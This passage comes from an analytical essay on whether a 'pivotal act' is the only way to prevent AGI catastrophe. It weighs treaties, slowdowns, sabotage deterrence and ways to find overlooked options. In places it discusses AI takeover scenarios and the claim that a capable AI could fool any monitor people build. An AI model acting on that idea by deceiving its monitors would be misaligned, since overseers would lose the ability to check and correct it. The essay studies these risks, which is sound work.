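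OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested an easier limit to measure, based on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models with perplexity below an agreed level until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other limits because companies could manipulate the score. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable. Pachocki points out that perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining.

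These ideas have more support inside the companies than one would expect from the argument for a pivotal act. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These are still only requests and promises, and the companies continue to compete.

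Practice could also do harm, because a voluntary delay that gains three days may persuade lawmakers that the industry is already slowing down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

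### Company slowdowns and laws on the three tests

A company that slows its own work forces nothing on others, and a government that regulates its own companies uses powers it already has. But a slowdown does not settle what the leader will do when it builds AGI. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Slowing down only as far as the lead over those states allows could therefore leave one American company in the position from which Yudkowsky expects somebody to perform a pivotal act.

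What companies and lawmakers have done so far is very small relative to the yearly risk. Like a pivotal act that gains only a few years, a delay helps only if somebody makes AI safer in the meantime. If researchers used a nine-month pause to cut a constant yearly risk from 10% to 8%, the chance of surviving the following 20 years would rise from 12% to 19%. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, item 4 is correct about restraint within one country, and company pauses and American laws are useful mainly for reaching the kind of agreement MIRI wants.

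OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that companies can slow down briefly without a law. A long slowdown would require American companies to stop together for months while Chinese companies caught up. No company has yet agreed to this, and of the three bills in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast companies develop AI.

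## Whether a failed search shows that no other option exists

None of the proposals so far clearly passes all three tests, so a defender of the pivotal act might conclude that no third option exists. Yudkowsky reasons similarly in item 7 of his 2022 list, where he argues that nobody has named a pivotal weak act because "nothing like that exists". In item 11 he adds that people have looked for one.

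Critch agrees with him about weak acts, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he quotes the passage and says he believes it is correct. They disagree about pivotal processes. Sceptics of those processes, such as the reader who asked Critch for three viable ways to regulate AI, reason in much the same way.

The same reasoning works against pivotal acts. A commenter on Critch's April post argued that if the strategy were workable, someone should be able to name an act that has a real chance of success and does not require solving alignment completely. The commenter had never heard of one. MIRI might have been keeping one secret, but it might also have been deluding itself. If failing to name an example proved that none existed, it would rule out pivotal acts along with the alternatives.

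### The no alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory because they have looked hard for a rival and found none. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, because nothing else seemed to fit the data. Experimenters did not find the Higgs particle until 2012.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search of this kind can support a theory. Their argument depends on the unknown number of rivals that would also fit the data:

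1. The fewer rivals there are, the more likely scientists are to find none.
2. The fewer rivals there are, the more likely it is that the theory scientists already have is the right one, since they had fewer wrong theories to hit upon.
3. So a failed search is evidence that there are few rivals, and through this it is evidence for the theory.

The proof requires that the failed search bear on the theory only through the number of rivals. It also requires some initial doubt about that number, so someone can reject the argument if they are certain that there are infinitely many rivals, but not if they merely suspect it.

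The theorem shows only that the support is greater than zero. A search can also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and Dawid and colleagues show that the failure may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. They assume that the problem's difficulty is independent of the number of rival theories, but *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) generalises the theorem beyond that assumption.

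Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, disputes the second step. He sees no reason why a theory should become more probable just because it has fewer rivals, since scientists do not pick theories at random. In his counterexample, ruling out one of ten hypotheses weakens a background belief that four of the others depend on, so those four become slightly less probable.

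Item 7 does not need the second step, because its conclusion is about how many options exist, but anyone who recommends a pivotal act needs something like it. Suppose a critic rules out Critch's immune system by arguing that a capable AI would fool any monitor people could build. This removes an alternative to the pivotal act, but it also makes the pivotal act less promising, because the company carrying it out would have to monitor its own capable AI.

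### How much a failed search is worth

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that no third option exists, and then a search finds none. How much the estimate should rise depends on the miss rate, the chance that the search would find nothing even if a third option existed. If *p* is the initial probability that no third option exists and *m* is the miss rate, the new probability is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*).

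Suppose the probability that no other option exists is 30% before the search. If the search had a 90% chance of missing an option that does exist, its failure raises that probability only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 32%. If the chance of a miss was 20%, the probability rises to about 68%.

| Miss rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 32% | 72% |
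| 50% | 18% | 46% | 82% |
| 20% | 36% | 68% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% | 90% | 98% |

To go from 30% to 95%, the search would have to miss an existing option no more than about 2% of the time.

Usually nobody knows the miss rate, the chance that a search overlooks an option that exists. Suppose it is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. A failed search then raises both the probability that no option exists, from 30% to about 44%, and the probability that the miss rate is 90%, from 50% to about 68%.

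A failed search is also much better evidence against many options than against one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of no third option, a 30% chance of exactly one, and a 40% chance of ten, and that the search misses each option 80% of the time, independently. If the search finds nothing, the probability of ten falls to about 7%, while the probability of none rises to about 51% and the probability of exactly one rises to about 41%. Learning that a theory has few rivals is already good news for a physicist, but it isn't enough to show that only a pivotal act can prevent disaster, because a single workable alternative would refute that claim.

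### Unconceived alternatives

The physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that two hypotheses in physics could form a strict dilemma, since nobody could be sure that no other was imaginable. The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this doubt into an argument from history, which he restates in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015). He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported reasonably well, and that later scientists thought of and accepted. His examples include the nineteenth-century theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin and Francis Galton. He concludes that even today's most successful theories probably have rivals that nobody has thought of.

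Modern theories may be much better than old ones, but Stanford thinks it less plausible that modern scientists are much more imaginative than their predecessors. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that a community can rule out alternatives well, even where individuals cannot, if it is large enough and rewards its members for looking for them.

Stanford answers that science has become more conservative as a profession, because professionals depend on their colleagues for jobs and grants, whereas wealthy amateurs could pursue any odd idea. In an experiment from 1977, referees gave higher ratings to papers that agreed with their own theoretical views. In another, from 2000, reviewers read made-up studies with equally strong evidence and preferred those of conventional treatments to those of unorthodox ones. In Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, researchers who share more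 information agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a wrong answer, because they drop alternatives too quickly.

Yudkowsky's own list includes an example from AI. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile mathematical function called a sigmoid. Researchers then discovered that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why alignment is so hard. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that really work. So he believes that simple solutions to alignment exist but nobody has found them. About pivotal weak acts, however, he writes that there is no clever reason why one exists but nobody can see it.

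These two views are consistent, but he needs a reason for treating the cases differently. The failed search cannot be that reason, because people have found neither.

Stanford's argument does not apply perfectly to strategy. Something is true about heredity whether or not anyone has thought of it, but there may be no strategy that saves humanity. The history of science is evidence that searches often miss what is there, but not that there is a third option to find, so it leaves people close to whatever probability they first gave to one existing. A third option would also have to be found before the first unaligned AGI to be useful, whereas a theory of heredity is still useful if it arrives fifty years late.

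### How thorough the search has been

Yudkowsky mentions only people "in this community", meaning the fairly small group concerned with AI alignment. When he wrote item 7, a few of them had been thinking about pivotal acts for about seven years, since the Arbital entry, and most of the others had been doing so for less than a year.

Many of the people who searched for a weak pivotal act may not have known exactly what would count as one. In *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a reader who had often seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" could not find an explanation of it. The reader asked why nanobots that eat only evil AGIs would not qualify, and wondered whether they would be too active to count as weak or whether it mattered that they would be illegal. People who cannot tell whether an example qualifies are more likely to miss one that does.

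People have also proposed candidates. LessWrong's *Pivotal acts* page lists posts about AIs that do mathematics and, from after 2022, about bacteria that decompose metal. So Yudkowsky means that nobody has *successfully* named a weak act, and somebody has to judge what counts as success. If the judges share the assumptions that made the problem look impossible, they may reject a good candidate, as the referees in the 1977 experiment might have done. But most of the candidates may simply be bad, and a judge can reject the bacteria proposal without being closed-minded.

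Some options may never become public. A participant in the debate on Critch's June post complained that people rarely say what they think about AGI in public, and that they all err towards sounding normal. Yudkowsky had an act in mind that he would not name. If others do the same, there may be more drastic options than the published ones, and readers cannot conclude from public silence that nobody has thought of any.

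The search for pivotal processes and other third options had barely begun in 2022. MIRI's draft treaty, Intelsat for AGI and MAIM all came later, and some of the people who proposed them, such as Eric Schmidt, came from outside the community Yudkowsky had in mind. None of these proposals is known to work. But people are still producing detailed new candidates every year, so they have probably not exhausted the possibilities, and the failure of a few readers to name three in a comment thread is very weak evidence that three do not exist.

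### The catch-all problem

One remedy is to add "anything else" to the list and give it a probability. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all, a term that *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces to Abner Shimony in 1970. The catch-all makes the list complete by definition, but it is hard to say what probability it should have.

People normally judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. A physicist in 1890 could do this for two rival theories of light, but not for "some theory that nobody has thought of", because that makes no predictions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the probability of this catch-all hypothesis utterly intractable.

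Some philosophers therefore leave the catch-all without a definite probability and compare only the hypotheses they can state. For example, someone might think that a treaty is twice as likely to succeed as an immune system, whatever else is possible. The figures might be 40% and 20% if the catch-all has no chance, or 20% and 10% if it has a large one. Either way, the treaty is the better choice. This method can rank the options on a list, but it cannot support the claim that the list is complete, because that is a claim about the catch-all.

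De Canson thinks philosophers have exaggerated the problem, because people can know something about the catch-all without knowing what is in it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may have no idea what kind of book it is and still be fairly sure that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many theories have failed can have good reason to expect that nobody has yet proposed the true one.

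For scientific theories, Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of rivals from how often similar theories in the same field have succeeded. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* responds to Tushar Menon's objection that the argument carries weight only with implausibly chosen starting probabilities. It argues that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. Strategy for surviving AGI has no such record of success, because nobody has yet tested a strategy to the end. Dawid and colleagues have the same worry about applying their argument to philosophy, where theories have no record of empirical tests.

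The closest thing to a track record is how people have revised their views of options they already knew. MIRI dismissed a worldwide halt for years and then came to prefer it. That reversal suggests some doubt is warranted when the same group is confident that an option would never work, though it doesn't show that unknown options exist.

### Choosing while aware that something is missing

Decision theorists have studied how people should choose when they suspect they have overlooked something. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above" to the ones a person can describe. With two possible actions and two known outcomes, there are four ways things could turn out, since each action could lead to either outcome. With the extra outcome there are nine, and the person can fully describe only four of them.

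The person then gives the unknown outcome a value as well as a probability. In Karni and Vierø's model, someone who fears the unknown acts more cautiously, and someone excited by it acts more boldly. New discoveries can reduce the sense of ignorance, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or increase it, as when the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. They prefer a "subjective" catch-all, which covers whatever a person thinks they may have left out. Past surprises can help to estimate it, especially in new or complicated situations. One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried at close to the necessary scale. A policy-maker might prefer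 the plan in every case they can describe but still reject it because of cases they can't. For example, if the describable cases have a probability of 80% and an average value of +10, and the other 20% has a value of −60, the plan's expected value is 8 − 12 = −4.

This reasoning counts against a pivotal act, which would be at least as new and as hard to reverse. But building AGI without one would also be unprecedented.

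Both works deal mainly with unknown outcomes, while the AGI argument concerns unknown options. Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions for future work, and Steele and Stefánsson set the question aside, though they think their model may be general enough to cover it. A simple calculation can still show when it is better to keep looking. Suppose a pivotal act would give humanity a 50% chance of survival, a third option would give it 90%, and waiting a year carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the pivotal act will still be possible next year, waiting is better as long as the chance of finding a third option within the year is above about 7%. With a yearly risk of 10%, that chance has to be above about 14%. If the opportunity to carry out the pivotal act will disappear within the year, as Yudkowsky fears it might, waiting is much riskier.

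Steele and Stefánsson also consider a rule for people who expect to become aware of more possibilities. Under this rule, if nothing else about them will change, their confidence in a claim now should equal the average confidence they expect to have in it later. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will discover a workable third option within five years therefore cannot be 95% sure that none exists.

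### The direct reason in item 7

Defenders can reply that item 7 does not depend on the failed search, because Yudkowsky also argues directly that an AI powerful enough to stop every other AGI project would be dangerous. Physicists do not need to examine every design for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. If Yudkowsky's argument is as good, the search hardly matters. If the argument made someone 90% sure that no weak act exists, a failed search that would miss an existing one 90% of the time would raise their confidence to about 91%.

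This reply is fair, and it is the stronger half of item 7. It also explains why Critch can accept the item while rejecting the strategy. But the reasoning assumes that an AI able to find solutions people could not have found would be dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview outdid expert reviewers when it found its attack on HAWK, but it was not able to take over the world, so an AI can evidently exceed human experts at one task without being lethally powerful in general. Yudkowsky may still be right about weak acts, because nobody has shown that any such task would stop other AGI projects, but an AI can be more useful without being dangerous than his argument allows.

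The direct reason also covers only weak acts, not governments that close laboratories by law. To argue against treaties and pivotal processes, defenders of the argument have to rely on evidence about politics, such as the slow progress on restricting gain-of-function research. That evidence makes success look unlikely, but it does not rule out every possible arrangement the way a physical law would.

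### Who bears the burden of proof

Yudkowsky asked Critch for a less vague plan in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. This was reasonable, because Critch was recommending a strategy. But if Critch cannot provide such a plan, he has only failed to show that his strategy works. Anyone who claims that no strategy works has to support that claim separately. A sceptic who says only that nobody has established either claim does not have to prove anything.

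Courts are stricter than scientists about treating a failed search for alternatives as proof. Van Basshuysen points out that a lack of other suspects is usually not enough to convict, because the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. A company that carries out a pivotal act would impose its decision on billions of people who had no say in it, which is a reason for a similarly high standard. However, a court can acquit and leave things as they were, while doing nothing about AGI may be fatal. Demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt before anyone acts could therefore also be a mistake.

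How sure people need to be that no other option exists depends on how likely the pivotal act is to go well. Suppose people can either attempt a pivotal act or commit to finding a third option. If they commit to the search, they have a 90% chance of survival if they find a third option in time and no chance if they don't.

| Chance that the pivotal act succeeds | How sure people should be that they will find no third option before choosing it |
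|---|---|
| 50% | More than 44% |
| 20% | More than 78% |
| 5% | More than 94% |

If people start out 30% sure that no other option exists, and their search would miss an existing option 20% of the time, a failed search would make them 68% sure. That is enough in the first case but not in the others. Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment implies a very low success rate, so the required confidence is very high, and a small community cannot reach it by searching for a few years.

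## Ways to test a list of options for gaps

A search for options can fail because the searchers share a blind spot. Psychologists have measured how much people overlook, both when reading someone else's list and when writing their own.

### Experiments on missed options

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which three psychologists tested whether people notice gaps in a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. One group of college students saw six kinds of problem: battery, fuel, starting system, ignition, other engine trouble, and mischief. Two other groups saw only three of the six. Every version ended with "all other problems", and the psychologists warned the students that the named categories probably did not cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused.

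Students whose diagram showed all six named problems put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Those whose diagram left out the starting system, ignition and mischief should have put 46.8% there, because that heading now also covered the missing problems. Their figure only about doubled, so they moved about a fifth of the missing share to "other" and the rest to the problems they could see. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If the same happens with good outcomes, a list that names only one way to survive AGI will make survival look less likely than a fuller list would.

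Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that expertise helped more. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but even they did not fully adjust.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a diagram: they don't think of them, they file them under a vaguely worded category, or they trust that the diagram includes everything important. The first explanation held up best, vague categories made the problem worse, and trust in the diagram explained none of it. So a warning that a list is incomplete probably won't help much, because readers still have to think of what is missing. "Pivotal act" is also vague enough that readers could file a missing option under it, for example by counting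 a treaty as a pivotal act.

The way a list divides its options can also affect how important they look. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012 reprint) reports that a problem looked more important when the diagram split it in two. A list with five kinds of treaty and one line for "better defences" could therefore make treaties look more promising than they are.

People do no better when they write the list themselves. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* summarises several studies in which students had to suggest actions that might solve a realistic problem. They rarely thought of every action worth considering, and substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of their ideas. The psychologist Charles Gettys, who worked on many of these studies, published a fuller evaluation with colleagues in 1987.

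*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. In the other studies, people came up with more and better alternatives when they used their own objectives as prompts. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016) found that experience and prompting with objectives both help.

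One way to find missing options for AGI is to start from what humanity needs. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names three needs: ways to make more capable AI safe, ways to tell how dangerous a given AI is, and the ability to hold back when it is too dangerous. "Burn all GPUs" serves only the last. Starting from the need to judge danger leads to other options, such as tests good enough to convince a careless developer that its next model would kill the developer too. Some developers might ignore the results, but such tests could reduce the number of developers whom somebody has to stop.

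These experiments concern cars, campus problems and personal choices, so their numbers do not apply to AGI. But there is little reason to expect people to do better on a harder problem without feedback. Slovic and colleagues also report that people are overconfident in judgements they cannot check. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they knew which of two causes of death was more common, they were right 73% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its foundation fail. None of the ranges contained it.

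### Crossing the dimensions of an option

Morphological analysis forces people to consider options that would not otherwise occur to them. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine. The analyst picks a few dimensions on which options differ, lists the possible values of each, writes down every combination, and crosses out the impossible ones. The analyst then has to consider each remaining combination, including the odd ones.

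For AGI, the dimensions could be:

- **Who acts:** one company, one state, or many states
- **By what means:** stopping other AGI projects, making them safe, or protecting the world from the unsafe ones
- **With what tools:** with or without an AGI
- **On what terms:** by consent or by force, in Critch's broad sense, which includes hacking and threats

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The table shows the 12 that stop other projects.

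| Who acts | With AGI, by force | With AGI, by consent | Without AGI, by force | Without AGI, by consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | **Burns all GPUs** | Uses its AGI's profits to buy out its rivals | Struck out | Pauses and asks its rivals to follow |
| One state | **Disables every rival's data centres** | Shares its AGI's benefits with countries that stop | Sabotages rival projects, as in MAIM | Pays other countries to stop |
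| Many states | Use a joint AGI against outsiders | Offer outsiders a share in a joint AGI | Impose a halt on countries that refuse | Agree on a halt among themselves |

The two cells in bold are pivotal acts in the narrow sense. One cell is struck out because a company without an AGI cannot force the whole world to do anything. This contradiction requires all three values, since companies can act without AGI, companies with AGI can use force, and states can use force without AGI. Analysts usually look for contradictions between two values at a time, because one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it, but that method would miss this case.

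Nine cells remain in the table. Excluding the company without an AGI for each of the two other means leaves 22 more. The dilemma therefore names two of 33 combinations and treats the other 31 as futures in which somebody eventually builds a fatal AGI. That may be true of all 31, but a defender has to give a reason for each, or one reason that covers them all.

The grid is most useful where a cell has no well-known proposal. One such cell is a state that protects the world by force without an AGI. A government could break into badly protected computers and repair them without asking their owners. The FBI did something similar on a small scale in 2021, when it got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers in the United States and told the owners afterwards. A larger programme could reach many of the computers whose owners never install updates, which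 would otherwise weaken the defences Christiano hopes for. Abroad, the same repairs would look like a cyberattack. They would also do nothing against an engineered disease, so they could only be part of a solution.

Many proposals fit more than one cell. MIRI's draft treaty combines consent among its members with force against countries that build superintelligence anyway. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation to control computing power, but would also give every participating country the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI anywhere in the world. It calls for countries that do not lead in AI, such as France and the United Kingdom, to start the process. The grid's "many states" category does not distinguish this from an agreement led by the United States and China.

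A grid can miss options because whoever drew it up left out a dimension. It also omits sequences, such as MIRI's preferred plan of a halt followed by human enhancement. With 33 combinations, there are 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible sequences of two different ones, far more than anybody has examined.

### Comparing lists

Another way to look for gaps is to compare lists that different people made for different purposes. Arbital's early list had three entries. More recent authors have offered many more, and each divides up the possibilities differently.

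Bostrom's list does not start from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that such technologies exist and will make devastation extremely likely if technological development continues and the world stays roughly as it is, with weak policing, weak global governance and people with a wide range of motives. He derives four responses by removing these conditions one at a time:

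- restricting technological development
- changing people's motives, so that nobody wants to do the damage
- policing that reliably stops individuals before they act
- global governance that reliably stops states

If the hypothesis is true, anything that reliably saves civilisation has to remove at least one of the conditions, so the list is complete in a sense, but its completeness depends on very broad entries. "Restricting technological development", for example, covers everything from a ban on one laboratory method to the end of all science.

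Bostrom thinks changing motives would achieve little against a weapon that anyone could use. Halving the number of people who want to destroy the world might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because a few of them, or even one, could be enough. Changing motives would work better while only a small group can use the technology, and he suggests, for example, screening the staff of certain biology laboratories. Frontier AI is still limited to a small group, with few companies and perhaps a few hundred critical researchers. Kulveit's idea of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously is a way to change motives within that group, and the grid had no place for it.

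For policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors at all times. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. He acknowledges that such surveillance could entrench a tyranny. It would also be excessive as a response to AGI while developers need large data centres, because inspectors can monitor the chips instead of people.

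In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith classifies outcomes with yes-or-no questions. People fail if rogue AIs take control. Otherwise, they have "avoided" the problem if nobody built superintelligent agents, "handled" it if somebody built them but people can't safely use their main abilities, and "solved" it if people can safely use those abilities. People may also get the main benefits of superintelligence without solving the problem, for example from narrower AIs or human minds running as software.

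This classification has no gaps, because each question has some answer in every future. But its categories are not plans, and "avoided" covers a treaty, a collapse of the chip industry, and the present day. Someone could also "solve" alignment in Carlsmith's sense without performing a pivotal act or preventing the disaster. He points out that one developer might gain safe access to superintelligence too late, when somebody else's rogue AI is already loose or too many careless rivals remain.

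His essay on waystations is more practical and lists milestones that would make the remaining work easier, including a global pause, enhanced human intelligence, AIs that do alignment research, mathematical proofs that an AI is safe, and a coalition of countries that care about safety. A commenter wanted to separate these from "endgames", in which the risk is negligible for good or for long enough to plan carefully. A pause could be either, depending on how long it lasts. Someone who mistakes a list of milestones for a list of solutions will overestimate how many ways out humanity has.

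MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios: a global halt, an American national project to dominate AI, light regulation much like today's, and mutual threats of sabotage. The national project would include a pivotal act in the narrow sense, since the United States would use superintelligence to crush competing projects. MIRI rates the risk of losing control of AI as high for the national project and light regulation, medium for threats of sabotage, and low for a halt, though it says a halt is "not a complete strategy". *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls this the broadest published plan because it considers how to get a good outcome from each of four futures, but four is a small number if there are dozens of combinations to consider.

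In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, arranged his plans on a single scale by how hard the world tries. *The current bottleneck is political will* tentatively estimates the risk of an AI takeover as about 45% under Plan D, where perhaps ten people in each company work on safety measures, and about 7% under Plan A, a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Plans B and C lie between them and depend on a willing American government or a willing leading company. An option that falls between two points on this scale differs only in effort, so it isn't a new kind of option. But the scale leaves out options that differ in other ways, such as enhancing human intelligence.

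The table compares the three lists that name distinct strategies and shows which options each treats as a separate entry.

| Option | MIRI's scenarios | Carlsmith's waystations | Bostrom's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country dominates through AI | Yes | No | No |
| Worldwide halt | Yes | Yes | Yes, for especially dangerous technologies |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Yes | Yes | No |
| International coalition or governance | Only as part of a halt | Yes | Yes |
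| Using AIs to make AI safe | No | Yes | No |
| Enhanced human intelligence | No | Yes | No |
| Changing people's motives | No | No | Yes |
| Close monitoring of everyone | No | No | Yes |

Each list lacks at least three options that another includes. Comparing the lists also improves the grid by adding "changing developers' motives" as a fourth means and enhanced people as a third kind of tool, which doubles the number of combinations from 36 to 72.

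However, agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors read each other's work. MIRI says its scenarios are only illustrative and draw partly on other people's writing. MIRI took the threat of sabotage from *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Carlsmith uses that paper's term for it. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists dominance, relinquishment, immunization, standardization and co-production. His "dominance" closely resembles MIRI's national project, but both draw on Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Bostrom's list depends least on the others, since it is older and covers all dangerous technologies, and it includes two entries that neither of the other lists has.

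### Estimating what every list has missed

Comparing two lists can also give an estimate of how many options both miss. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch is marked. Software engineers use it to estimate how many faults two reviewers both missed.

Suppose one person lists 12 options and another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first person found 60% of the second person's options. If the first person also found 60% of all options, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together the two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different options, so about four are missing from both. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of options they share.

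The calculation assumes that the second person worked independently. Suppose this person also copied three more options from the first list. The second list then has 13 entries, 9 of them shared, and the estimated total falls to 12 × 13 / 9, or about 17. The two lists still contain the same 16 options between them, but only about one now seems to be missing. If the second person had copied the whole first list, the estimate would be exactly 16 and the lists would look complete.

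Independent lists can mislead in the same way if some options are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 30 options, 10 obvious and 20 obscure. Each person has a 90% chance of thinking of each obvious option and a 10% chance of thinking of each obscure one. On average, each person will list 11 options, and two people's lists will share about 8. The estimate is then about 15, half the true number. Options that nobody could think of today don't affect the calculation, just as a biologist's estimate leaves out fish small enough to swim through the net.

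The estimate can also be too high. If an engineer and a diplomat each list ten good options in their own field and only one option appears on both lists, the estimate is 100, even if there are only 25.

The method's estimates for the published lists vary widely with how the entries are counted. MIRI has four scenarios and Carlsmith has eleven waystations, if three different uses of AI labour count separately. Both include the halt and the threats of sabotage, which gives an estimate of 4 × 11 / 2 = 22 options in all, of which 13 are known. If the three uses of AI labour count as one, the estimate drops to 18. But both lists take the threats of sabotage from the same paper, and Carlsmith mentions MIRI's leaders as supporters of a pause. If the two shared entries are excluded for that reason, the lists have nothing in common and the formula divides by zero. Bostrom's four responses and Carlsmith's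 nine waystations also give 18, if a coalition of countries counts as global governance. If it doesn't, they share only one entry and the estimate is 36.

None of these totals is very reliable. They also count kinds of option regardless of whether they would work, including some that would make things worse. At most, they show that the lists overlap very little, even though the sources draw on each other. One would expect more overlap if the lists had nearly exhausted the possibilities.

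### Looking back to 2022

Later events could have shown gaps in a list of options that someone called complete in June 2022, when Yudkowsky published his argument. The table shows some options people began to take seriously after that.

| Option | By June 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Yudkowsky mentioned it as an exception, and MIRI thought it too difficult | MIRI campaigns for it, and Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in 2025 |
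| Joint international AGI project | MIRI had mentioned a multinational developer in 2017 | Detailed plans in 2023 and 2026 |
| Government standards and monitoring | Known, but a low priority for many people worried about AI | Three bills in Congress in 2026 |
| Waiting periods before a new AI helps build the next | No well-known proposal | Anthropic is trying one, and California lawmakers have proposed another |
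| Mutual threats of sabotage | No well-known proposal | MAIM in 2025, and later versions with many states |

Most of these ideas already existed, but people came to take them more seriously. In 2023, Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* named four useful kinds of work and noted that two of them (standards and monitoring, and information security) got little emphasis from people trying to prevent extinction. Many of the same people assumed that a third, careful AI projects, did more harm than good. By the end of 2026, governments and companies were working on all of these. Searching for new ideas would not have helped in these cases, because people had already thought of the options and set them aside.

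Some recent plans mainly add detail to an old idea. The AI Futures Project calls its proposal Plan A, the same name Greenblatt gave his strongest scenario. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it as a verified deal between the United States and China that would first buy time by prohibiting a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better and better AIs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* stresses that the plan is a road map, not a prediction, and describes what would happen if America made good decisions from a dangerous starting point. The detail is useful because it gives critics something to check, but the plan falls in a cell of the grid that Bostrom's 2019 list already covered.

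Waiting periods are a new way to regulate companies, but regulation is a familiar strategy. Mutual threats of sabotage come closest to a new kind of strategy. Bostrom had considered deterrence, but mainly for deterring individual criminals with the prospect of getting caught. States had also sabotaged each other's weapons programmes long before 2022, but the idea that the threat alone might hold back every leading AI project was new.

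If that counts as one new kind of option in four and a half years, and new ones keep arriving at the same rate, the chance of another in any given year is about 20%. In the earlier example, putting off a pivotal act for a year was worthwhile if the chance of finding a working third option was above about 7%, so a new option would need about a one in three chance of working. MAIM's critics would put its chance much lower. One event is also a poor basis for estimating a rate, and counting waiting periods as another new kind of option would double the rate.

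### Role-playing exercises

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. He valued war games partly because an opponent will make moves that the planners had not imagined.

Several groups have run such exercises about AI. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies over many simulated years. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games in 2024 and found that players often reached international agreements, which other players then strained. They also found that computer security mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

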